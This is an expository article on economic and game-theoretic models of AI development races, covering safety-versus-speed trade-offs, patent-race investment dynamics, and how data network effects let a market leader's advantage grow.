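# Data Network Effects and Endogenous Investment in Models of AI Development Races

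## What a model of an AI race contains

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals. Researchers have written mathematical models of such races since the early 2010s, mostly to find out when competition pushes developers to neglect safety. Many of these models treat each developer's strength as fixed, but in the industry it keeps changing, for at least two reasons. One is the data network effect, in which people who use an AI product leave data that can improve it, and the better product may attract more users. The other is that developers change how much they spend when a rival gains or falls back. Economists call this investment endogenous when a model derives it from the developers' own incentives. Both affect whether an early leader stays ahead and how fast and dangerous the race becomes.

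### Players, prizes and equilibrium

A race model is a game in the mathematical sense, and its players are the developers, often just two. Each has a capability, a number that measures how quickly it could build the technology without precautions. The player with the highest capability is the leader, and the others are followers. Each player chooses how much safety it wants, and safety slows it down. A rule then determines the winner from the players' capability and safety. Under the simplest rule, the fastest player wins for certain. Other models use a contest function, a formula that converts each player's effort into a chance of winning, so a weaker player sometimes wins.

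The prize is the value of arriving first, which modellers largely have to guess. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that it may be small, since latecomers can free-ride on the front-runner's research and enter a market they understand better. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line, and suggest it may be a perpetual race in which the prize is staying in front. Finally, the modeller has to decide what the players know, especially whether they can see how capable their rivals are.

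To predict what players will do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would end up sitting alone. So a game can have more than one equilibrium, and the players may not like the one they end up in.

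Races that unfold over time need a stricter definition of equilibrium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and the state of the race consists of both firms' capabilities and the progress of safety research. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, not on how the firms reached it. Two Markov strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other from every possible state.

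### Spending that responds to a rival

If one of two bakeries on a street buys a faster oven, the other has to decide whether to buy one, buy two, or give up the morning trade and sell cakes. A model with fixed investment assumes that each bakery spends a set amount on equipment, such as 1,000 a month. A model with endogenous investment specifies each owner's costs and benefits and derives the spending from them, so one bakery's spending can change when its competitor changes.

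A halfway option is a reinvestment rule, a fixed formula that turns income into investment. For example, each bakery might spend a fifth of its revenue on equipment. Investment then rises and falls with sales, but the owner never considers whether another oven is worth buying.

AI companies sometimes behave like the bakers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December 2025, moving resources into ChatGPT and delaying advertising plans after Google's Gemini 3 narrowed OpenAI's lead. Three years earlier, Google had declared its own code red in response to ChatGPT. OpenAI shifted effort from one project to another, which need not mean that it spent more in total. A model of endogenous investment can cover both shifts between projects and increases in total spending.

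### Data network effects and their relatives

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) opens with Google Maps, the standard illustration of a data network effect. Data from drivers' journeys improves the traffic predictions for other users, including new ones. Better predictions attract more drivers, whose journeys supply more data.

A smart thermostat such as Google's Nest also improves with use, because it learns when a household likes the heating on, but this doesn't improve the neighbours' thermostats. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning, and they call what happens in Google Maps across-user learning. Both are data feedback, a general term for any loop in which using a system improves it. Only across-user learning is a data network effect. Within-user learning creates a switching cost, because a household that changes brands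 must train its new thermostat from scratch.

Modellers describe either loop with a learning function, a curve that relates product quality to the data or usage a firm has accumulated. If the curve keeps climbing, the firm with the most users keeps improving fastest, but if it flattens early, a latecomer can reach nearly the same quality with far fewer users.

People often confuse data network effects with ordinary network effects, in which users value other users directly. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but people don't use Google Maps to reach other drivers. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, notes that ordinary network effects come from current users, while across-user learning draws on both current and past users. A messaging app would become worthless if everybody left, whereas a mapping service that lost its drivers could still use what it had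 learned from them, at least until the roads changed.

Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, that data usually protect a leader less than ordinary network effects do. A challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, but it can overcome an ordinary network effect only by winning over the users themselves. A firm may also learn all it usefully can from relatively few customers. And it has to keep cleaning, securing and processing data to benefit from them, while a marketplace with many buyers and sellers keeps creating value even when its owner stops innovating.

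Economies of scale are a third effect. Training an AI model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so a developer with more customers has a lower cost per customer, even if no one has learned anything. Aspenia Online's *A business model for digital integration* defines economies of scale as depending on how much a firm produces in a given period, and learning-by-doing as depending on everything it has produced or invested so far. For example, an aircraft factory is learning by doing if it builds its hundredth plane more cheaply than its tenth.

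Varian (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, thinks that "data network effect" is just a new and misleading name for learning-by-doing. Economists usually model learning-by-doing as a fall in unit cost, or a rise in quality, as cumulative output grows; his rule of thumb is that unit cost falls by 10 to 25 percent each time output doubles. Varian worked for Google at the time, and Google would obviously benefit if regulators found no network effects in its data. Hagiu and Wright see real differences from the traditional theory: learning from data makes customers willing to pay more instead of making production cheaper, a firm can tailor what it learns to one customer, and the product can improve while people are still using it.

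This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Varian's already allows for rising quality. His more useful point is that learning takes deliberate investment, so a company with a lot of data gains nothing if it does nothing with it. If so, data feedback and endogenous investment are hard to separate, because how much a developer gets from its users' data depends on how much it spends on learning from that data, which depends on the advantage it hopes to gain over its rivals.

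### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known race model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, includes neither data network effects nor endogenous investment. The paper appeared as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. The model's simplicity makes it easier to see what adding these forces would change.

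There are n teams. The model draws each team's capability c uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. With probability s the winner's AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.

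If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity", or how much they dislike a rival's victory. When e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, the gaps between teams tend to be large and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, skipping precautions is almost the only way to win.

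Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake, the follower must make up the distance D by cutting its own precautions, so it can win only with a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which comes to (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers to snatch the victory when

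s − D > (1 − e)s, that is, when s > D/e.

The leader's payoff is s, so it wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower. It chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The follower could win with a safety level of 0.2, worth 0.2, or concede, worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by trying to win. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the follower could have won with a level just under 0.3, worth almost 0.3, while conceding would have been worth only 0.25. The leader therefore always wins, but it accepts a 60 percent risk of disaster to keep the follower from overtaking it. With the same lead, an enmity of 0.2 would allow complete safety, while an enmity of 1 would raise the probability of disaster to 0.8.

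Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by es. But the cut also adds ε of risk in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.

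Averaging over all the capabilities that the draw could produce gives an overall probability of disaster. For an enmity of 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues yield these values:

| Teams | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
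| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually make things worse. When all capabilities are public, this is because extra teams narrow the gap between the best team and the runner-up. With n teams the gap averages μ/(n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five. The exception is the fall from 3 to 1 percent, where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are five.

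The result on information drew more attention, because it suggests that openness is dangerous. According to the abstract, danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The body of the paper supports a narrower claim. Complete ignorance is never riskier than private or public knowledge, but either of those two can be the riskier one. In the table, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at μ = 1 and riskier at μ = 5. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, weaken the result further. They object to the assumption that the top score wins for certain and replace it with a contest function. Public knowledge is then riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small edge in performance almost guarantees victory, so the warning against openness mostly disappears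 for a technology whose research involves a good deal of luck.

### What the model leaves out

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams don't spend anything to become more capable. In the restatement by Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, capability covers a firm's "talent, money, and other resources" but is assigned at random, so no team can decide to raise more money. By contrast, Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the AI company Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year, compared with Anthropic's fourfold. At those rates, the ratio between the two budgets shifts by a third every year, which is a large change in something the model holds fixed.

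In the model, the teams sell nothing before the race ends, so they have no users to supply data. No team can improve its product through use, and a popular team has no advantage over an obscure one.

The model also leaves out time. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the outcome follows immediately. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and mention a dynamic process as one possible refinement. Static models remain in use. Fudenberg and Koh also class the recent work of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, as static, although firms in that model divide their resources between speed and safety.

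The model does not include time, so a team that starts 0.2 behind stays 0.2 behind and can make up the difference only by being reckless. In a real race, a follower can learn from the leader's publications, hire its staff or imitate its products. Through this process, known as diffusion, a lead may shrink even if the leader does nothing wrong.

These omissions matter most for the formula s = D/e, in which a larger lead makes the leader safer. If that held generally, it would be better for one developer to be far ahead. Several later authors partly agree. Askell and colleagues remark that a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues states are most likely to race when they are about even. But the pattern does not always hold, even when the gap is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise work by Stafford and co-authors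 in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones.

The harder case is when developers fight over the lead itself. While the lead D is smaller than the enmity e, the leader's expected payoff is D/e. With an enmity of 0.5, each extra 0.1 of lead is therefore worth 0.2, so a leader would buy that much extra capability if it cost less than 0.2.

Investing can leave the follower worse off. At the same lead of 0.2, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If the follower invests enough to close half the gap, the leader cuts its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, and the follower's payoff drops to 0.1. To benefit, the follower must overtake the leader by more than 0.1, which requires a capability gain of more than 0.3, even before counting the cost of the investment. At an enmity of 1, however, the follower gets nothing from losing, so any overtaking is an improvement.

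A follower might give up, in which case the lead grows and the leader can be more careful. Or it might overtake the leader, which gives the old leader the same reason to retake the lead, and the two may never be far enough apart for either to be safe. In either case, the formula still applies to the gap that remains after this spending, and a larger gap allows more safety. But a large lead today does not mean the race will end safely, because today's lead affects what both sides spend tomorrow. The outcome depends on whether falling behind makes a developer spend more or less.

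## Theory of how rivals' spending responds to a lead

Economists studied how falling behind changes a firm's spending long before anyone modelled AI races. Most of this work concerns patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to make it gets the patent. The earliest models have no leaders or followers, but they explain how competition determines a firm's research budget.

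### Budgets that firms set once

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), several identical firms each decide once, at the start, how much to invest. The investment sets a constant monthly chance of making the discovery. Each firm chooses the amount that maximises its expected winnings minus its cost, given what the others choose. When more firms enter, each invests less because each is less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it.

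Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how the firms pay and got the opposite result. Their firms pay month by month until one wins, and each spends faster when it has more rivals. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains why with a formula. A firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more equals the prize minus the value of still being in an unfinished race. If the prize is worth 100 and a place in the unfinished race is worth 30, a firm that wins today gains 70. If new rivals reduce the value of that place to 20, winning today gains it 80, so it tries harder. Its total spending may still fall, because the race ends sooner.

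An AI developer that builds a data centre before it starts training pays upfront, as in Loury's model, while one that rents computing by the hour pays as it goes, as in Lee and Wilde's. So there is no general answer to whether an extra competitor makes each developer spend more.

Vickers objects that neither model really describes a race, because no firm can be ahead. In both, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so a firm that has worked for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that has just started with the same budget.

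### A contest for a prize of 100

The simplest way to model one firm's advantage is to give it a lower cost of effort. If we ignore the delay before the prize arrives in Loury's model and assume that a firm's chance of discovery is proportional to its effort, the model becomes a contest. A firm with effort x wins against a rival with effort y with probability x/(x + y). This is the simplest version of the Tullock contest function, the one economists use most.

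Let the prize be 100 and let a unit of effort cost each firm 1. An extra unit of effort raises the first firm's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², so the firm keeps adding effort until

100y/(x + y)² = 1.

Its rival does the same with x and y swapped. Both conditions hold only when each firm spends 25. Each then wins half the time and makes an expected profit of 25.

Now suppose a unit of effort costs the follower 2. The follower stops adding effort when 100x/(x + y)² = 2, while the leader's condition stays the same. Dividing one condition by the other gives x = 2y, and substituting gives y = 11.1 and x = 22.2. The leader wins two times in three, but both spend 22.2, because the follower makes half the effort at twice the cost per unit.

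| Follower's unit cost, relative to the leader's | Each firm spends | Leader wins | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 times | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 4 times | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 91% | 82.6 | 0.8 |

In general, if the follower's cost is k times the leader's, each spends 100k/(1 + k)² and the leader wins with probability k/(1 + k). With a bigger cost advantage, the leader therefore wins more often, and it spends less because its opponent competes less hard. Economists call this the discouragement effect, though here both firms, not just the follower, cut their spending, and by the same amount.

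A firm may also be discouraged because it has less to gain than its rival, even if their costs are equal. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If the leader would gain 100 by winning and the follower only 50, their efforts are again 22.2 and 11.1. This matters in longer races, where the follower may have less to gain from a round because winning it would only bring it level with the leader.

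Research can speed up even when spending falls. In the example, the follower's costs went up. If the leader's cost falls to 0.5 instead, as it might if users' data made its research cheaper, each firm still spends 22.2. But the leader's effort rises from 25 units to 44.4, while the follower's falls from 25 to 22.2. Their combined effort rises from 50 units to 66.7, even though they spend less in total.

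### How a small lead can make a follower quit

The follower always spends something in the contest, but it may quit altogether in a race that unfolds over time. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can be enough to make the follower quit.

Two firms do research at the same fixed pace, but one started slightly earlier. The longer a firm has been researching, the more likely it is to make the discovery on any given day. The patent on the discovery would repay the costs of one firm, but not of two that both stay until the end. Early research loses money because success is unlikely, so a firm begins only if it expects to continue into the later period, when success is more likely.

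If both rivals keep spending, the leader eventually has enough experience to expect a profit even if the follower never quits, and from that day the leader will not quit. The follower has slightly less experience and would still lose money against a rival that stays, so it quits that day. But then its earlier spending is a bad investment too, because it will leave before the profitable period arrives, and it would do better to quit a day earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the start, so the follower never begins.

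Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, because even a tiny lead makes the follower quit. Discovery in this model is partly luck, so a firm that starts a week late has almost the same chance of winning as its rival. It still quits because it can never become the favourite. The leader can always stay ahead by carrying on, and the market has room for only one of them.

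Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result with different rules. Their two players take turns to move towards a finishing line, and longer moves cost more. Once one player is far enough ahead, the other stops, and the winner proceeds as if it had no rival. How far is enough depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that is behind can make the leader give up if it values the prize much more, because the leader knows that its rival would answer any effort with a greater one.

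### What keeps a follower in the race

These results hold only if the leader sees every move its rivals make and progress is fully predictable. Fudenberg and colleagues relax each assumption in a separate model.

In their model of hidden progress, a firm can rest, take one step or take two in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Rivals see each other's position only when the period ends. If both firms cross the finish line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 10, two steps cost 30, and the leader has one step to go.

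If the firms are level, both sprint. Each pays 30 for an even chance at 100, which leaves an expected profit of 20.

If the follower is one step behind, both firms choose their moves at random. If the leader were sure to walk, the follower would sprint and force a tie, but if the follower were sure to sprint, the leader would sprint too and win outright. In equilibrium, each firm sprints 40 percent of the time, and the follower quits the rest of the time. The leader's expected profit is 70 and the follower's is zero.

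If the follower is two steps behind, even a sprint can't save it. It quits, and the leader walks over the line for 10.

Total spending therefore averages 60 when the firms are level, 30 when one step separates them and 10 when two do. A larger prize would not bring a follower two steps behind back into the race. Better information would make a follower one step behind quit too. If the firms could observe each other twice as often, the follower would quit at half the distance, and if they could observe each other continuously, it would quit at any distance. Visible progress thus ends the spending race sooner in this model, whereas for Armstrong and colleagues visible capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

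Uncertain progress can also keep a follower in the race, but only if luck can change who is ahead. Luck also mattered in the race that the late starter never entered, but it could not put the late starter ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues then divide research into two stages, so that a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final one. A follower that makes the preliminary discovery first becomes the favourite, and the old leader may quit. Economists call this leapfrogging. The hope of it can keep both firms in a race that would not be profitable for both if they stayed to the end.

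Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms in a two-stage race also choose how fast to work. The equations are simple to solve if there are no fixed costs or discounting and cost rises with the square of speed. Suppose each firm initially spends 100 a month. When one completes the first stage, it raises its spending to 112 and the other cuts its own to 49. The follower still has a 40 percent chance of completing the first stage before the leader wins. If it catches up, both firms raise their spending to about 346.

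Both firms' effort jumps when the follower catches up because the old leader now has more to lose and the old follower has more to gain. Each firm's extra effort then gives the other a reason to add more. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations with a wide range of costs, prizes and interest rates. In these simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its effort, and it was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high or the prize was small. They did construct a special case in which a firm that fell behind could increase its effort.

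In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader also works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) likewise found in the laboratory that effort was highest when players were tied, although an earlier experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support.

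### Escaping the competition

AI developers sell products during the race, whereas firms in a patent race earn nothing until one of them wins. Some recent models account for this difference. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), for example, a firm's income at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers built the standard model of this kind of competition in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001). Its firms improve their technology one step at a time, and a follower has to match the leader before it can overtake. The race has no finishing line, and a firm innovates for the extra profit. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines this incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests minus the profit it would earn if it didn't.

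Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 10 a month and the firm behind earns nothing. If two level firms compete gently, they might earn 4 each, so pulling ahead is worth an extra 6 a month and catching up is worth 4. If level firms are in a price war and earn only 1 each, pulling ahead is worth 9 and catching up is worth 1. In both cases the level firms have more to gain than the follower, and a price war makes the difference larger. The level firms therefore spend heavily to pull ahead of each other. Catching up also gives the follower a chance to pull ahead later, so it may keep trying even when drawing level would earn it very little.

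In patent-race models, as in step-by-step models, firms compete hardest when they are level. But the leader in a patent race invests more than the follower because its prize is still to come, while a step-by-step leader is already earning profits from its lead. If a second step would raise its monthly profit from 10 to 11, it gains only 1. Gilbert discusses the same problem for monopolists as the "replacement effect": a new technology partly replaces profits the firm already earns from the old one. When a single step gives the leader almost all the profit it could earn, it stops innovating. The follower eventually catches up, and both firms compete hard again.

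In this model, a little imitation keeps firms level more often, and firms innovate hardest when they are level. But if copying is too easy, a lead disappears before the leader recovers its investment, so no firm wants to invest in gaining one. Imitation can therefore speed up or slow down an AI race, depending on how easily followers can copy.

### Whether the gap tends to grow

Vickers also considered firms that compete for one patent after another. Suppose one firm is a step ahead, and the next patent will either put it two steps ahead or bring its rival level. Each firm is willing to bid up to the difference between what it would earn by winning and by losing.

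Suppose level firms would fight a price war and earn nothing, while a firm two steps ahead would earn 20 and its rival nothing. The leader will bid up to 20 for the patent, and the follower has no reason to bid, at least if only profits after this patent count. The leader wins and moves further ahead. If competition is gentler, so that level firms earn 40 each and firms two steps apart earn 60 and 10, winning is worth 20 to the leader and 30 to the follower. The follower therefore wins, and the firms are level again.

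In both cases, the leader bids more whenever the two firms together would earn more with a wide gap than without one. In the price war, they would earn 20 with a wide gap and 0 without one; in the gentler market, they would earn 70 and 80. Fierce competition between equals therefore tends to produce a dominant firm, while gentler competition lets the lead change hands. This suggests that a price war among AI developers may not keep the market open.

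Budd, Harris and Vickers developed the idea in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), in which two firms spend continuously and the gap between them depends on both their spending and chance. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' joint profits, though other forces, including the cost of effort, can outweigh this tendency.

The rule seems to contradict the lazy leader of the step-by-step model, but the leader's expectations about what happens if it does nothing differ between the two models. In an auction somebody always gets the patent, so a leader that doesn't buy it loses it to the follower. In the step-by-step model the follower might take years to catch up, so a leader that does nothing will probably keep its position for a while. Vickers recounts an earlier debate among economists on this point. Gilbert and Newbery used an auction model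 to explain why monopolies last, and Reinganum replied that uncertainty about who will make the discovery can reverse the result. Gilbert and Newbery attributed the difference to the order in which firms move, and Vickers found no entirely satisfactory assumption about that order when firms commit their whole budget at the start.

The argument suggests that a leading AI developer has a strong reason to keep spending if it expects a rival to match it within months, and much less reason if it feels safe for several years.

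### Shocks that reopen the contest

Deng and colleagues study how much two rivals spend trying to win a prize, relative to its value. In the single contest above, equal rivals spend a total of 50, half the prize's value. Even in a long contest, their combined spending often stays well below that value.

Their main example is a tug-of-war in which a player must get a set number of battles ahead to win. Each victory raises the winner's stake in the next battle relative to the loser's, so an early lead tends to grow. Once the lead is large enough, the leader is almost certain to win, even far from the finish, because the other player has nearly stopped fighting. Total spending stays well below the value of the prize, however large the required lead.

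Deng and colleagues attribute this to the lasting value of early victories, which count throughout the contest because a win followed by a loss leaves the players exactly where a loss followed by a win would. If a player must instead win a set number of battles in a row, a single defeat erases the leader's progress. When the required run is very long, a player that has won the last three battles has hardly more than an even chance of winning overall, and the two sides' combined spending nearly equals the value of the prize.

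Outside shocks can also limit how long past wins matter. Suppose that after each battle of the tug-of-war, the score has a fixed chance, even a small one, of returning to zero. If winning requires a large enough lead, almost any lead will disappear before it becomes decisive. The follower therefore has a reason to keep fighting, and total spending again approaches the value of the prize.

A complete reset is extreme, so Deng and colleagues also consider one that leaves the leader with an advantage. In each round, conditions may change, and the leader then has to defend its position in a contest that heavily favours it. Otherwise, it keeps its position. Whoever leads after the last round takes the prize. The leader will probably survive any single challenge, but over enough rounds it will almost certainly lose one. Deng and colleagues compare this to Nokia, which dominated mobile phones until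 the smartphone arrived, and to Kodak and digital photography.

A new training method that made existing know-how obsolete would be a similar shock in AI, though the leader would keep its data centres and customers. The result also depends on the contest being long. If the leader can finish before conditions are likely to change, the follower has little reason to wait for a shock, and the discouragement effect returns.

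### Conditions that widen or narrow a lead

Spending is most likely to widen a lead when both sides can see who is ahead and progress is too steady for the follower to leapfrog the leader. The leader also benefits if the market cannot support two developers that both spend heavily, or if two equal developers would compete away their profits. The follower then cuts back or quits, while the leader has good reason to protect its position.

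A lead is more likely to shrink when the leader already earns most of what it could, or when the follower can work in secret. The follower also has a chance when a discovery takes two stages, or when a new method makes the leader's experience less useful. These conditions keep the race open but don't guarantee that the follower will catch up. When firms are level, they spend heavily, and one of them soon pulls ahead again.

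A follower also doesn't have to outspend the leader to catch up. In the two-stage race, the follower spent less than half as much and still had a 40 percent chance of drawing level. Copying can improve its odds further. If copying an advance costs a quarter as much as inventing one, a follower that spends half as much as the leader moves twice as fast until it runs out of advances to copy.

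## Theory of how users' data can make a lead last

A follower can copy many of a leader's advances, but it can't easily copy the data that the leader's users generate. Economists disagree about how much those data protect a leader. In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) study data that make a firm's next improvement cheaper, and find that almost any early lead grows until one firm dominates. Hagiu and Wright study data that improve the product directly, and think such data usually protect a leader less than ordinary network effects do.

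### Data that make the next improvement cheaper

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, two firms each offer a free product, such as a search engine, and earn advertising revenue in proportion to their users. The firms take turns, with one deciding in each period how much quality to add before users pick the product they prefer. A firm whose quality exceeds its rival's by Δ gets a share (1 + Δ)/2 of users. Firms of equal quality therefore split the market equally, and a firm with a lead of 1 gets every user.

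An improvement of size x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period. The γ term is the same for both firms and makes large improvements disproportionately expensive. The α term works like a surcharge for the users a firm didn't have. A firm that served everybody pays no surcharge, while a firm that served nobody pays α for every unit of quality. The data themselves cost nothing, because they are a by-product of use.

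This example uses γ = 1 and α = 0.4, the values in one of Prüfer and Schottmüller's illustrations, and assumes that each firm considers only the current period's revenue. If the whole market is worth 1 a period, an extra unit of quality is worth 0.5 to a firm, so it keeps improving its product until x + 0.4(1 − D) reaches 0.5. The firm that moves first starts with half the users, so it adds x = 0.3 and takes 65 percent of the market. Its rival now has data from only 35 percent of users, so it adds only 0.24 and doesn't quite catch up.

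| Round | Leader adds | Leader's share | Follower then adds | Leader's share after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.24 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.23 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 74% | 0.20 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 81% | 0.18 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 92% | 0.13 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 100% | 0.10 | 95% |

The gap grows because each turn magnifies it. If the leader starts its turn 0.1 further ahead, its share of users is 5 percentage points higher, which lowers its surcharge by 0.02 and leads it to add 0.02 more quality. The extra 0.1 becomes 0.12, and the follower's turn magnifies it again. Each turn multiplies a difference by 1 + α/(2γ). If α were zero, both firms would add 0.5 on every turn and the follower would catch up every time.

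Data feedback and endogenous investment strengthen each other here. Data make improvements cheaper for the leader, so it chooses to spend more on them. Between the first round and the fifth, its spending rises from 10.5 to 11.9 percent of the market's revenue, while the follower's falls from 9.1 to 5.7 percent. The extra spending attracts more users, whose data make the next improvement cheaper still. A model with fixed budgets would leave out this change in spending and so understate how fast the lead grows.

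Firms that plan ahead have a further reason to invest, since gaining users now lowers their costs later. Prüfer and Schottmüller show that even with this incentive, a firm still invests more when it had more users in the previous period, as long as both firms remain in contention.

### How widely the tipping result holds

In the example, the market stays balanced only if the firm that moves first starts about 0.14 behind, with 43 percent of users. That gap exactly cancels the benefit of moving first. From any other starting point, one firm eventually takes the whole market. Similarly, Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that when firms plan ahead, the range of starting gaps that leaves both in contention shrinks to zero as the number of periods grows.

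The market can still tip toward the leader if products lose some quality over time. Users' tastes change, so a product that nobody improves gets worse relative to what they want. This hurts the leader more, because it has more quality to lose. If a product keeps a fraction μ of its quality from one period to the next, the market still tips as long as μ(μ + α/(2γ)) is greater than 1. With the numbers above, this holds for decay of up to about 9 percent a period.

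For patient firms that start nearly level, the proof covers only the equilibria that resemble those of a very long but finite game. Prüfer and Schottmüller rely on simulations for the rest.

### Why both firms then innovate little

By the end of the table, the follower adds 0.1 on each of its turns, and the leader cancels that gain by adding 0.1 on each of its own turns. Without the data effect, both would add 0.5.

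A leader that cares even slightly about the next period can end this back-and-forth by widening the gap from 1 to a little over 1.01, beyond which a follower with no users would lose money by investing in an improvement. This costs the leader about 0.1 percent of a period's revenue and protects the 5 percent of the market that the follower would have taken on its next turn. After that, neither firm invests. When α is at least 0.5, the leader doesn't need to widen the gap, because the surcharge alone cancels everything a follower without users could earn from an improvement.

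In the step-by-step models, the leader also invested less once it was far enough ahead, but the follower eventually caught up. Here the follower knows that the leader can answer any improvement more cheaply, so the discouragement effect is permanent. The leader keeps collecting data, which still keep rivals out even though it no longer uses them for research. If quality decays, the leader has to keep investing a little to stay where it is.

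This result comes partly from how the model treats revenue. In the model, a firm that already serves everybody can't earn more by improving its product, because the number of users is fixed and the product is free. An AI developer in that position could still charge more for a better AI system, or sell more use of it to the same people, so it would have reasons to innovate that Prüfer and Schottmüller leave out.

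### Newcomers and connected markets

Suppose an incumbent serves every user with a product of quality 1, and a newcomer has no users. To match that quality in one step, the newcomer would have to spend 0.9, nearly the whole market's revenue for a period. A firm with every user's data could make the same improvement for 0.5. If the incumbent's quality were 2, matching it would cost the newcomer 2.8. The incumbent also moves next, so a newcomer with the same technology needs more than half the users right away to win in the end. A newcomer with better technology can start with fewer, but its advantage has to be large, and some such newcomers will not find it worth entering.

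A firm that dominates one market may find it easier to enter others. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if data from users in one make innovation cheaper in the other. Their example is Google Maps. Google had a large stock of geographical data from people's searches for places before it offered a map. Makers of paper maps had no similar data because a paper map doesn't record how people use it.

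In the model, a firm enters a connected market once it is dominant enough at home, unless the cost of entry is prohibitive. Over a range of entry costs, it either stays out or eventually takes the whole market from a traditional firm whose costs don't depend on its users. Data from the new market may also reduce the entrant's costs at home. The entrant can then repeat the process in a third market and a fourth, which Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect. A traditional firm can prevent this only by improving its product enough, before the other firm arrives, to make entry unprofitable.

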